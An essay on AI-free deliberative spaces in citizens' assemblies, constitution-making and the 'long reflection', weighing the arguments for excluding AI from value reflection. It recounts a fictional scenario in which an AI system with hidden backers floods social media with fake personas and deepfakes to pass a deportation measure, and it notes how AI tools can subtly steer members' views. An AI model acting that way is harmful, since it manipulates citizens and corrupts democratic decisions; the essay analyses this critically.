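# AI-free deliberative spaces and the cost of excluding AI from value reflection

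## What an AI-free deliberative space is

An AI-free deliberative space is a setting in which people reason toward a judgment under a rule that bars AI from contributing, either throughout or at stated stages. Someone can welcome AI in medicine or tax collection and still think that people should settle certain matters among themselves, above all questions about values and a society's founding rules. Proposals for such spaces concern three settings: citizens' assemblies, in which people picked by lottery advise on public questions; the "long reflection", a long and safe period in which some philosophers hope humanity will think about its values before taking irreversible steps; and constitutional moments, when a society renegotiates its basic rules.

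Organisers of citizens' assemblies already have to decide which AI tools to allow, if any. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar bodies worldwide. They report that organisers are trying out AI for transcription, translation and summaries, while technologists and funders promise deliberation that costs less and reaches more people.

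### Deliberation, persuasion and manipulation

Deliberation means weighing reasons, alone or with others, in order to reach a judgment. Theorists of deliberative democracy, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) summarizes them, hold that collective decisions earn legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind them, not merely from a count of preferences. They also require participants to be free and equal, and willing to change their views when they meet a better argument. Chwalisz and colleagues require members of a group to give reasons for their claims, listen to one another with respect, and reach the outcome as a shared decision. Elections and referendums, which the Institute for Government classes as participatory processes, let far more people take part but don't require them to do any of this.

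The definition should also cover solitary thought. A member who thinks about a speaker's evidence on the train home is deliberating, and if she asks a chatbot about it, AI becomes part of the deliberation even if no one used it in the meeting.

Value reflection is deliberation about what one should want or care about, rather than how to get it. In practice the two are hard to separate. According to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, six parliamentary committees asked a citizens' assembly how the UK should meet its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The target was already law, so the question was formally only about means, but answering it involved deciding who should fly less or pay more. That is a question of fairness, on which engineers have no special authority.

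Persuasion is the broad term for changing what people think or want by communicating with them, and much of it is legitimate. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment. An expert who turns members of an assembly against a medical AI system by showing them its error rates has persuaded them. If she holds the error rates back until the last hour of a Sunday so that members will be too tired to question them, she has manipulated the members, even if every figure is correct.

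That definition does not require intent, which matters for AI tools. Shutaro Aoyama helped build Cartographer, a tool that uses questions to help members of Japanese assemblies work out what they think before they talk at their tables. Chwalisz and colleagues quote his assessment of its limits. He concedes that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries shape thought, and that being open about the design does not fix this. He calls this failure "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), meaning that the member mistakes coherence supplied by the system for her own. Nobody meant to steer her. She also saw the summary and could have rejected it, so it is debatable whether the tool bypassed her judgment or merely served it badly.

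### Why questions of value get special treatment

If a chatbot misleads an engineer about the load a beam will bear, the beam's performance will eventually reveal the error. When a chatbot talks someone out of caring about privacy, she judges the change by her new values, which make it look like progress. She would feel just as sure of her view if she had reached it through good reasons. She has no agreed test of the right answer outside her own values, so a person who goes astray on a question of value may never find out.

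Errors of value are much harder to check than errors of fact, but the difference is one of degree. People do catch some of their own errors of value, such as when a principle turns out to commit them to a conclusion they cannot accept, or when an old friend asks why they have changed. Consistency is a partial test, and so is agreement among people who started from different places. Some factual questions are nearly as hard to check. For example, nobody in the room will be alive to see whether a forecast about the year 2100 came true.

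What counts as going astray also depends on what values are. A moral realist, who thinks there are truths about right and wrong, will say that the misled person has missed one. An anti-realist, who thinks that people make their values, will say that she has ended up with values that she had too little part in making. The disagreement has consequences for AI. If there are moral truths, and a system could reliably find them, a realist might come to see deference to it as sensible, much as patients defer to a good doctor. For the anti-realist there may be nothing for the system to find, and deferring to it would skip the very activity that gives values their standing. (Plenty of realists also think that people should come to moral truths by their own reasoning, so the split is not clean.)

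These concerns apply to people as well as AI, since a demagogue or a charming facilitator can lead others astray just as undetectably. Caution about influence on values is therefore not enough to justify excluding AI. That takes a further premise about AI in particular, such as that a few systems talk to everybody at once.

### Three settings

DemocracyNext, which Chwalisz founded, describes a citizens' assembly as a group selected by lottery and broadly representative of a community, whose members spend significant time learning and deliberating with facilitators and then form collective recommendations. Climate Assembly UK followed the usual pattern. Its organisers say they posted 30,000 invitations from November 2019, 80% to random addresses across the country and 20% to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where they expected fewer replies. The lottery then produced 108 members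 who matched the population in demographics and in how much they worried about climate change.

Members then enter a learning phase, in which they hear and question speakers with differing views. They may also study on their own, and Citizen Network's *How to Create a Citizen Assembly* recommends background packs for individual reading alongside the group sessions. Members discuss the issues mostly in small groups. According to the Sortition Foundation's *It's not rocket science*, these groups typically sit at tables, each with a trained facilitator. Facilitators and staff gather each table's results, the assembly turns them into draft recommendations, and the members decide by consensus or by vote. Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends in early 2020, the later ones online because of Covid-19, and its members voted by secret ballot, as Involve's *How should UK tackle climate change* records.

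The long reflection is only a proposal, and it would involve all of humanity over a very long time. A constitutional moment lies somewhere between that and an assembly. *AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a sequence of essays, defines the term as a time when people must renegotiate the fundamental structures of their society, and describes the arrival of AI as one. Some of these moments are explicit and have a physical meeting place, as the American constitutional convention of 1787 did. Others may go unnamed and last for decades in courts, workplaces and family arguments.

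These differences affect what "AI-free" could mean. An assembly has a venue, a list of members and a closing date, so its organisers can write a rule excluding AI and say to whom it applies. For a long reflection, the rule would have to bind a civilisation. An assembly is therefore the easiest setting in which to work out exactly what exclusion would involve. The settings can also overlap, since a society in a constitutional moment may convene an assembly to help draft its new rules. The Institute for Government lists constitutional reform among the subjects that governments and legislatures have referred to assemblies.

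### Where AI can enter an assembly

Sammy McKinney, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, has mapped eleven uses of AI across the stages of an assembly. He intended the map as a guide to careful adoption, with human staff checking what the systems produce, but it serves equally well as a list of uses for an AI-free assembly to exclude.

| Stage | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Sort public submissions into themes, to help set the agenda |
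| Learning | Simplify and summarise the reading |
| Learning | Suggest questions for members to put to speakers |
| Learning | Answer members' questions when no expert is present |
| Discussion and decision | Facilitate the small groups |
| Discussion and decision | Measure the quality of the discussion as it happens |
| Discussion and decision | Play devil's advocate against an emerging consensus |
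| Discussion and decision | Combine the results of many groups |
| Discussion and decision | Draft consensus statements |
| Follow-up | Present the results to different audiences |
| All stages | Translate |

Several of these are in use. A platform built at Stanford runs small online groups and holds every participant to the same speaking time, Chwalisz and colleagues note. At an assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, 40 members deliberated in seven languages, and a tool called Dembrane gave each of them a summary of the day in their own language after a facilitator had checked it. In the London borough of Camden, the think tank Demos has brought together 41 randomly selected residents for three online sessions on adult social care, part of a €1 million trial of whether AI-powered tools can bring public deliberation to many more people. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes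 the early sessions.

McKinney's map covers the AI that organisers choose to deploy, but members can also use their own chatbots. Organisers might even encourage this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes that AI help participants one-on-one before the group first meets, by providing information and coaching people who find it hard to put their views into words. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that members who explore the topic with a chatbot unsupervised may arrive with answers rather than questions. They also describe schemes in which a model trained on a person's stated preferences deliberates in that person's place.

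### A scale of exclusion

These entry points can be arranged by their distance from the table where members talk. That gives a scale with five steps, each of which keeps the prohibitions of the steps before it:

1. No AI at the table.
2. None in facilitation and drafting.
3. None in the evidence.
4. None used by members between sessions.
5. No prior exposure, meaning no AI influence on members before they enter the assembly.

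Organisers have less control the further a rule must reach. The points are ordered by that reach, not by how much harm AI could do at each one. A slanted evidence pack, for example, might sway an assembly far more than a clumsy devil's advocate.

Some existing positions fit on the scale. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that society should keep large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at arm's length from formal democratic processes, though they can strengthen the informal public sphere where citizens look for information and form groups. On a natural reading, this bars AI from the table, the drafting and perhaps the evidence, but leaves members free to use it at home. The position of Chwalisz and colleagues does not fit on the scale, because they sort tools by whether they strengthen or replace a member's own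 capacities. They would accept live translation at the table but object to a machine that writes the group's consensus.

To see what each step would forbid, suppose a parliament plans a new constitutional article on what AI systems may decide, and asks 96 citizens to recommend its content. At Climate Assembly UK's ratio of letters to members, organisers would need to post about 27,000 invitations to fill the seats. The members sit at 12 tables of eight, each with a facilitator, and meet over six weekends: two for learning, two for discussion, one for drafting, and one for amendments and a secret ballot. They consider whether an AI system may refuse a welfare claim or pass a prison sentence, and whether a human must be able to overturn its decision. Part of the answer depends on facts, such as how often these systems err compared with officials and judges. The rest is value reflection, such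 as asking whether it matters to a prisoner that a human passed the sentence, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

The example is invented, but similar proposals exist. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans choose three "constitutions" for AI models, the documents that set out a model's values and directives. Federal contracts would be conditional on a model following one of the three.

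With no AI at the tables, the eight people at each one talk only to one another and their facilitator. No AI system generates counterarguments, and nobody may consult a chatbot during the discussion. If one member speaks only Portuguese, the organisers must find a human interpreter. An assembly with seven languages, like the one in Esch, would need a small team of interpreters. The facilitator could still use software that monitors the discussion and privately alerts her to who has not spoken, and the organisers could use a language model to write up the day.

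Excluding AI from facilitation and drafting means that 12 facilitators take notes by hand, and staff merge the 12 sets on Saturday night. Chwalisz and colleagues say this kind of work takes many hours, though facilitators they spoke to consider it central to the process when members do it together. The rule also bars AI mediators, which draft statements or summaries to help a group find common ground. Members would write the article themselves, with help from a human lawyer.

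If AI is banned from the evidence stage, people must write and simplify the reading pack. They must also sort the public's submissions for the agenda if organisers would otherwise have used a model. Members who think of a question after the expert has left must wait until the next weekend to ask it. A strict rule would exclude testimony from a witness who drafted her slides with a chatbot, and organisers would have trouble finding witnesses who complied. Members who must decide what AI may decide could also reasonably ask to watch a system decide a sample welfare claim. That seems acceptable if the system is an exhibit and someone else explains it, but much less so once members ask the system for its opinion of the article. An evidence pack made without AI can still be influenced by the industry. In Frazier's scheme, experts from government and industry would compile the council's training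 materials.

Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends from the end of January to the middle of May. Under a rule against AI use between sessions, a member could not use a chatbot to explain a paragraph on administrative law in her briefing pack, rehearse her argument or write her opening remarks. She could still ask a relative, who might have consulted a chatbot. She would also have to avoid or ignore the AI-written answers that many search engines now place above their results. The organisers would mostly have to rely on her word that she had followed the rule.

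The bar on prior exposure would cover what people did before the first letter went out. Taken literally, it conflicts with the lottery, because if organisers reject everyone who has discussed politics or AI with a chatbot, the 96 no longer resemble the population. Most damagingly, people who rely on AI every day would have no seat in a body that decides how far the state may rely on it. A looser version might ask members to give up chatbots for some months before the first weekend, or to declare what they have used. Members who gave them up would still bring any opinions that chatbots had already helped them form.

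## The case for keeping AI out of citizens' assemblies and constitution-making

Few people who write about assemblies defend a complete ban on AI. The best arguments for one come from authors who would still let AI translate or take notes. Their arguments concern protection (closed meetings keep out synthetic voices), recognition (citizens owe one another a human hearing), capacity (people's judgment weakens when they delegate it) and ownership (whoever builds the tool shapes the outcome).

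All of these arguments face the same reply: assemblies without AI already rely on outside help. Someone selects the experts, trains the facilitators and writes up the results, and members use search engines at home. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly describes hearing from experts and interested groups as part of its normal work. If members may rely on all of this, it isn't obvious why a language model should be off limits. This reply weakens some of the arguments much more than others.

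### Protection from synthetic voices

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman imagines a European country in the spring of 2029. An AI system with hidden backers detects public anxiety about immigration and a slowing economy, and fills social media with posts that look like messages from neighbours. It drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportations and a near-total halt to new asylum claims, and identifies the people most likely to sign. A petition that would once have taken activists years qualifies in days. During the campaign, invented mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed factory workers argue for the measure in perfect local dialect across thousands of online forums. A faked recording of a political leader endorsing it spreads before anyone can debunk it. The measure passes with 58% of the vote.

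The story is fiction, and Altman stipulates that the campaign works. How much such messages move voters is an empirical question. But adding a voice online costs almost nothing, and people judge what their neighbours think partly by how many voices they hear. In the example of the 96 citizens who draft a constitutional article on AI, the organisers fill every seat by lottery and each member has to attend in person on a Saturday morning, so a campaign cannot buy an extra seat. Computer scientists call gaining influence by inventing identities a Sybil attack, and a lottery followed by a physical meeting is a very good defence against it.

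Altman wants watermarks on AI-generated political content, strict liability for fake grassroots campaigns, and a compulsory delay between a petition's success and the vote so that citizens can hold moderated debates. He does not propose closed rooms, but he concedes that some AI models can already erase watermarks and that legislators are slow. Chile, for example, passed a cybercrime law in 1993 and did not add phishing to it until 2022. These concessions strengthen the case for a closed room, because members who meet face to face don't need to know which online voices are real.

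However, meeting in a room keeps out fake participants but not false information. By 2029 the 96 members would have spent months reading the same posts as everybody else, and they would also check claims at home. Andrew Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, cites a Pew Research Center study which found that people open far fewer links when Google puts an AI-written summary above its search results. A member who looks something up may well read the summary and stop there. Organisers who invite public submissions also risk receiving floods of synthetic ones. Banning AI from sorting submissions would not prevent this, and the defence is to check who sent them.

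Keeping AI out of an assembly also can't protect the public debate that follows. Altman lists Chile's 2022 constitutional plebiscite among recent cases of AI-driven interference, but his source concerns 202 uninvestigated complaints about disinformation, not AI specifically. Whether or not AI was involved, the trouble came during the campaign, after an elected convention had finished its draft, which voters then rejected. An assembly that only advises before a referendum would submit its article to the same public that Altman worries about. The protection argument is therefore much stronger for a body that makes the final decision.

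### Why entrenchment raises the price of a manipulated decision

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, popularized the term "constitutional moment" and developed the idea in *We the People*, a series of books that began in 1991. He divides politics into two tracks. In normal politics, elected officials bargain and pass laws while most citizens attend to their own lives. On rare occasions, a movement persuades much of the public to take up a fundamental question. Its supporters propose a change, defend it against serious opponents through years of argument and several elections, and win such broad support that courts come to treat the result as the considered judgment of the people. Ackerman's main American examples are the founding, Reconstruction after the Civil War, and the New Deal of the 1930s, which changed the constitution's meaning largely without formal amendments. Once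 the moment passes, judges hold ordinary politicians to what the people decided.

This theory gives a specific reason to fear Altman's scenario. Ackerman treats sustained mobilisation and repeated election victories as evidence that a movement speaks for the people. If AI systems can easily manufacture crowds and arguments, they can fake some of that evidence, and judges might then spend decades protecting a mandate that was partly faked.

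Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. An amendment to the US constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 states can block a repeal. If manipulation causes a bad decision with probability *p*, and the bad rule does harm *h* each year for *T* years, the expected harm is *p* × *h* × *T*. If a parliament would repeal a bad statute after five years, but a bad constitutional article would last for 50, the expected harm from the same manipulation is ten times as great for the article.

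A bad decision can also remove a means of reversing it. Altman describes a November 2024 referendum in Qatar in which 90.6% of voters approved ending elections for the Shura Council, the country's legislature. The vote took place only a few weeks after the emir's announcement. Altman doesn't attribute the result to AI, but Qataris can no longer use those elections to reverse it.

Entrenchment alone does not justify excluding AI, because it also makes honest mistakes more harmful. Let *q* be the probability that AI help would have prevented a bad decision, perhaps by spotting a loophole that tired members overlooked. The expected harm from excluding AI is then *q* × *h* × *T*. The rule's long life multiplies the expected harms of including and excluding AI equally, so which is greater still depends on whether *p* or *q* is larger.

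*p* probably grows with the stakes, which could tip the balance. People who want to steer a decision will spend more on one that lasts 50 years, whereas nobody works to cause honest mistakes. But supermajority rules force a manipulator to win over more people, and organisers check important texts more carefully. The argument from entrenchment is therefore persuasive for members who have reason to expect a determined adversary, but much less so where the main danger is a badly drafted article.

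### Recognition and the human hearing

Sorota, head of research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, objects to AI decisions even when they are correct. He draws on Hegel, by way of Francis Fukuyama, to argue that people want more from a political order than comfort and security, and also want others to acknowledge them as free and equal. Only a being that can respect or disrespect them can do this, and Sorota thinks AI systems can do neither. A citizen therefore goes unrecognised when an AI decides their fate, however good the outcome. In his view transparency doesn't help, since "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". He expects such citizens to grow resentful and, with no accountable person to confront, to turn their anger on others.

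His example is the Dutch government's use of automated systems to monitor welfare benefits, which led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. The case is weaker evidence for his argument than it looks, because families would also have been furious with a human official who falsely accused them. It doesn't show that people resent correct decisions by machines.

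Sorota writes mostly about AI systems that decide for citizens, but his argument also applies to what members of an assembly owe one another. Suppose a member lost a welfare claim and had to move in with her sister. If the other seven people at her table read an AI summary of her story instead of hearing it from her, they may learn the facts, but none of them has listened to her, and she cannot see whether her story changed anyone's mind. Ireland's assembly on abortion is the best real example. Chwalisz and colleagues count the testimony of people affected by the abortion laws among its most consequential moments, and they find it hard to imagine a generative model having a similar effect.

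The reply about experts and facilitators does little to weaken this argument, because they are people who can listen to a member, take her seriously or insult her. Search engines don't weaken it either, since nobody expects them to listen. But this also means the argument excludes little. It counts against AI that replaces a listener or a decision-maker, but not against AI translation, which lets members hear people they otherwise could not.

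The argument is also weaker when applied to people outside the assembly. The 96 members recognise one another, but nobody hears the millions who will live under their article, who can at best tell themselves that people like them were there. Sorota wants to run many more assemblies and connect them to the public, using AI to make that affordable. He approves of a civic assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, that used AI to record and analyse its discussions so that highlights could be shared with the public if members consented. Supporters of a full ban have to explain why hearing a few people without AI is better than hearing many with its help.

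### Capacity and the loss of judgment

Chwalisz and colleagues think the value of assemblies goes beyond their recommendations. They say members also practise skills, such as giving reasons and tolerating disagreement, which weaken like muscles without use. The paper borrows a distinction between complementary and competitive tools from the researcher David Krakauer. An abacus is complementary because someone who trains with it can still do arithmetic without it. A tool is competitive if the person's own ability declines once the tool is gone.

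The strongest form of the worry is that if people routinely ask AI what to think about public questions, fewer citizens will be able to tell when AI's answers are bad, and people will notice the loss only when those citizens are needed. Sorota compares this to the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev invited more open public debate and many citizens struggled to take part constructively after decades without practice. The comparison is loose because the Soviet state punished independent political activity, which chatbots do not do.

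Chwalisz and colleagues cite some direct evidence. In several studies, people who had taken part in assemblies showed more tolerance of opposing views, more trust in fellow citizens and more confidence that they could influence politics. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026), as little as ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading comprehension lowered people's performance once the help was gone. But that experiment measured short tasks rather than group discussion over several weekends. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few tools have undergone Krakauer's test, so they mostly have to reason about whether a tool is likely to strengthen or weaken people's own abilities.

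Assemblies already depend on outsiders, which is a problem for anyone who uses the capacity argument against AI alone. A human facilitator who does all the work of guiding a discussion also leaves members no better at guiding one. Chwalisz and colleagues admit this and say that a good facilitator gradually withdraws. An expert who tells members what to conclude weakens their reasoning in the same way. The capacity argument is therefore an argument against excessive help, whether it comes from people or AI.

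The argument that assemblies help maintain a population's judgment through practice also depends on their becoming much more common. If each of the 1,000 or so assemblies and similar bodies to date had 100 members, they would have trained about 100,000 people worldwide, which is far too few.

Chwalisz and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a tool produces a measurably better recommendation and members understand why it is better but could not have reached it alone. They think there is no single answer to whether organisers should accept it. For a constitution, there is a good case for accepting it, because the quality of the text matters much more to the people who will live under it than whether 96 assembly members got practice in deliberating. The capacity argument is therefore more convincing for a town that holds an assembly every year than for a single constitution-making body,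 where the quality of the text matters most because it is hard to amend.

### Ownership of the tool

Critics who make the ownership argument usually target the Habermas Machine, an experimental AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Participants write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft. Participants rate the results, and the cycle repeats. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) identifies several political choices in this design. The developers had a language model generate "potentially divisive" questions, so anything everybody already agreed on, perhaps wrongly, would not come up. They also made agreement the goal, and participants never argue with one another. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández,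 2025) concludes that the design gives humans a secondary role. DeepMind's researchers have said they don't plan to use the system publicly, but any AI mediator would involve similar choices.

The choices a model's builder makes matter more when the builder has an interest in the result. If the assembly's 96 members use a commercial model to help draft their article on what AI may decide, they are getting help from a company whose products the article would regulate. Courts do not let one of the parties write the judgment, even if that party promises to be fair. The bias could be as small as a summary that calls human review of welfare decisions a "delay", and members would have no reason to notice it.

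But humans already exercise this kind of power over assemblies. At the European Commission's European Citizens' Panels, Oleart and Palomo Hernández watched facilitation staff summarise and categorise what members had said. The organisers then combined the groups' proposals and wrote the final set that members voted on. An AI tool at that stage would replace an influence that members could already hardly see. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *From Efficiency to Deliberation* that organisers often present the selection of members as a technical step, although someone has to decide which social categories the lottery should balance. They recount that an algorithm excluded people from Pacific Island states from the Global Assembly, an international citizens' assembly, in the name of fairness, although climate change threatens those states more than most.

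Defenders of exclusion can still argue that the biases of 12 human facilitators partly cancel out, while 12 copies of one model share the same bias at every table. If hundreds of assemblies used that model, they would all lean the same way. Members can also question a facilitator or ask the organisers to replace her. This is a good argument against giving one company's model a central role, but a weaker one against all AI, since organisers could use several models, or public ones such as Spain's ALIA, which Chwalisz and colleagues recommend even though such models may perform worse at first. For an assembly on AI itself, however, almost every company with a leading model has a stake in the outcome, so the rule against conflicts of interest comes close to banning commercial tools.

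### The sanctuaries manifesto and actual restrictions

An essay in The Conversation offered a manifesto for "AI-free sanctuaries" in 2023, while the European Parliament was working on the EU's AI Act. Its author borrowed the idea from Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of digital surveillance, who had invoked the old right of refuge in churches and monasteries. The manifesto has four provisional articles:

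- People may opt out of AI support in sensitive areas that they choose, for as long as they choose.
- Opting out must never cost them anything economically or socially.
- Everyone has the right to a final decision by a human.
- Public authorities, together with civil society and private actors, will define sensitive areas, such as education and health, and groups, such as children, that need protection from intrusive AI.

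The author says that a sanctuary requires stricter regulation of AI's uses, not a ban, and the essay does not mention assemblies. Its first article would not create an AI-free assembly, because an individual right to opt out protects a member from using AI herself but not from having to answer arguments that another member's chatbot wrote. An AI-free space needs a rule that binds everyone in it, including members who would prefer to keep using AI.

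No legislature appears to have adopted the manifesto. The EU's 2024 AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI and requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it contains no general right to refuse AI. The author also wanted a prohibition on AI-powered search engines, but Google now shows AI summaries above many of its results.

No citizens' assembly, parliament or constitutional convention appears to have barred AI from its own deliberations in 2025 or 2026 to protect members' judgment. Public examples suggest that use is growing. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026), a September conference paper, studies what happened when organisers gave members a chatbot. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes an assembly that recommended limits on AI use by its district administration, but not on its own use. Its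 members accepted AI in principle but asked that no AI system alone make decisions affecting people's rights or benefits.

Many assemblies have been AI-free in practice. Sorota notes that Ireland's assemblies have not yet used AI, and Climate Assembly UK finished more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. But an assembly that avoids AI out of habit can start using it whenever a new contractor offers a cheaper service.

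Organisers may eventually restrict AI for the more practical reason that it puts people off. In a survey experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, found that people were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it, and expected it to be of lower quality. The effect depended on attitudes to AI, so an AI-assisted assembly might lose sceptics in particular. That would be a serious flaw in a body that decides how much power AI should have. However, an AI-free assembly could lose people who need AI tools to take part. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, also argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation with AI. That would justify only a temporary restriction.

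### The selective version

Chwalisz and colleagues reject both a blanket ban and unrestricted use. They name seven "deliberative muscles" and ask of each tool whether it would strengthen them or do their work:

- Self-reflection: examining one's own values and beliefs.
- Reasoning: testing evidence and expert claims.
- Dialogue: listening, responding and giving reasons.
- Vulnerability: sharing feelings and tolerating conflict.
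- Collaboration: turning individual views into a shared judgment.
- Imagination: picturing alternatives clearly enough to discuss them.
- Facilitation: guiding a group well.

They also distinguish three kinds of AI use by how much members lose. Using AI for transcription, translation and scheduling saves labour and takes almost nothing from members in practice. A first-pass summary does some of the members' thinking, but can be worthwhile if they then examine it critically. Having AI facilitate, make sense of a discussion for members, or take the place of another person defeats the assembly's purpose.

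Applied to the 96 members and their six weekends, these criteria give roughly the following rules. Some of the placements are matters of judgment.

| Stage | Allowed | Allowed if people rework the output | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first weekend | Scheduling; an app that asks members what they value and why | Sorting public submissions into themes | A chatbot that infers a member's views from her demographics |
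| Learning (two weekends) | Turning a human-written evidence pack into audio or video | Filtering members' questions for the experts | Weighing the evidence for members; a simulated welfare claimant |
| Discussion (two weekends) | Translation; transcription; private prompts that help a new facilitator | Pointing out an objection that the group has passed over | An AI moderator that rations speaking time; software that softens harsh words |
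| Drafting (one weekend) | Searching for similar articles in other constitutions | A first grouping of notes from the 12 tables | A model that writes the consensus text |
| Amendments and ballot (one weekend) | Translation | Simulating the effects of an amendment | An AI agent that argues or votes for a member |

The selective version saves the most labour at the drafting weekend, which is also where its decisions are hardest. A model could produce a rough grouping of the tables' notes in minutes, sparing staff from merging them by hand, and members could rework it on Sunday. But some practitioners told Chwalisz and colleagues that the room loses energy when AI takes over this work. A first draft also tends to set the terms of the argument, even when people are free to reject it. Members could avoid some of this by grouping the ideas themselves first, then checking the model's version for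 anything they had missed.

The table is based on the capacity argument, and the other arguments would support drawing the line elsewhere. Translation does not weaken members' skills, and it helps them listen to one another, but the company behind the translation system influences every word a Portuguese-speaking member hears, which would concern someone worried about ownership. Software that points out neglected objections is more troubling. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of it because it sharpens disagreement. In this assembly, though, a system that reminds members that judges make mistakes too would influence their debate about whether machines should replace judges. It would be reasonable to allow that tool in an assembly on housing and bar it from this one.

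The selective version is also harder for organisers to apply than a ban, because they must judge every tool in its setting. Krakauer's test would settle some cases, but only if researchers followed members for months after they stopped using the tool. Chwalisz and colleagues call for long-term studies of this kind. The organisers of the 96-member assembly would have to choose their tools before anyone had the results.

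## The long reflection and the place it gives to AI

Supporters of the long reflection want humanity to wait, for centuries or more, before it settles its future. The philosopher William MacAskill was promoting the idea by 2018, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known account of it in *The Precipice* (2020).

### Safety first

Ord's book, quoted in *What is existential security*, proposes a strategy in three phases: humanity reaches existential security, holds the long reflection, and then achieves its potential. An existential risk is a risk of permanently destroying that potential, through extinction or something like a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The risk has to stay low because even a small risk, repeated every year for long enough, makes a catastrophe almost certain.

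In the second phase, people work out what kind of future would be best. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, reproduces Ord's statement of the aim, which moral realists and anti-realists could both accept. He hopes people will reach the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, and failing that, whatever they would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If disagreements remain, he would look for the best compromise between the remaining views, which might mean dividing the galaxies among them.

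Only then would humanity take irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies. The phases overlap, because Ord does not require a finished answer before anyone acts, only enough confidence in the broad direction before each potentially irreversible step. He expects progress in most areas to continue in the meantime, and compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields ran for centuries. He also suggests ways to keep options open without banning anything outright, such as delaying a choice or requiring a large supermajority for it, as many constitutions do.

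*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects proposed lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. MacAskill argues for patience because past generations were confident and badly wrong about morality. Even Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics, defended slavery. If humanity were to last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up the same share of its life as about seven hours of an 80-year life, and few people would call seven hours too long to spend choosing a career.

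It is less clear who would do the thinking. Ord writes of what "we" truly desire, and *Reading List Preview* asks who that includes. Most people alive during the Renaissance had no part in it. Those who turn up for a long reflection will mostly be people who enjoy reflecting, and they may come to think that anyone who disagrees hasn't thought enough. A citizens' assembly addresses this by choosing its members by lottery and paying attention to who is missing. The long reflection has no such mechanism, and Ord is wary of giving it one because he thinks a formal structure could increase the chance of getting stuck.

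### What Ord and MacAskill say about AI

*The Precipice* leaves open whether the long reflection would come before or after superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. Readers soon asked about this, since a superintelligence that shared human goals could presumably speed up the reflection or even finish it. Ord answered in a 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. He had pictured the reflection coming before superintelligence, partly because humanity does not have to run the risk of building one. In an ideally managed world, he wrote, people would instead develop "lots of narrower and safer tools", such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and Mathematica.

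Ord would delay a technology that might cause an existential catastrophe until people are sure that the risk is low, find that they can't avoid it, or work out a safer version. They could then adopt it if they judged it worth having. The long reflection would therefore postpone a few radical technologies but allow limited tools, so it is not an AI-free space like an assembly that bars AI from the room.

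A theorem prover suits this role very well because it checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises and leaves the choice of premises, including moral ones, to the user. Today's chatbots are harder to classify. They are not superintelligent, but they aren't narrow either, and they will discuss the meaning of life with anyone who asks. Ord asks whether a technology could do irreversible damage, whereas Chwalisz and colleagues ask whether a tool weakens the people who use it. A chatbot that slowly made everyone's moral opinions more alike would fail the second test long before anyone considered it an existential risk.

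Ord thinks that MacAskill also had a period before superintelligence in mind, but MacAskill's 2018 interviews fit that reading poorly. He described a world with vastly more intelligence than today's, and considered what should happen once people could control the AI systems running the economy. He thought it would be reckless to tell such systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred to have them do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgment or handed it over gradually over a very long time. On this version, AI takes part in the reflection as an adviser from early on.

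### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) has since argued for a broader goal he calls "viatopia", a stage from which a society is likely to reach a future close to the best one possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground to help them find out where to go. For a society, higher ground might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and collective deliberation that lets better arguments win over time.

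By his exact definition, a society is a viatopia if the expected value of its future is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless future qualifies, but one with the chances reversed does not.

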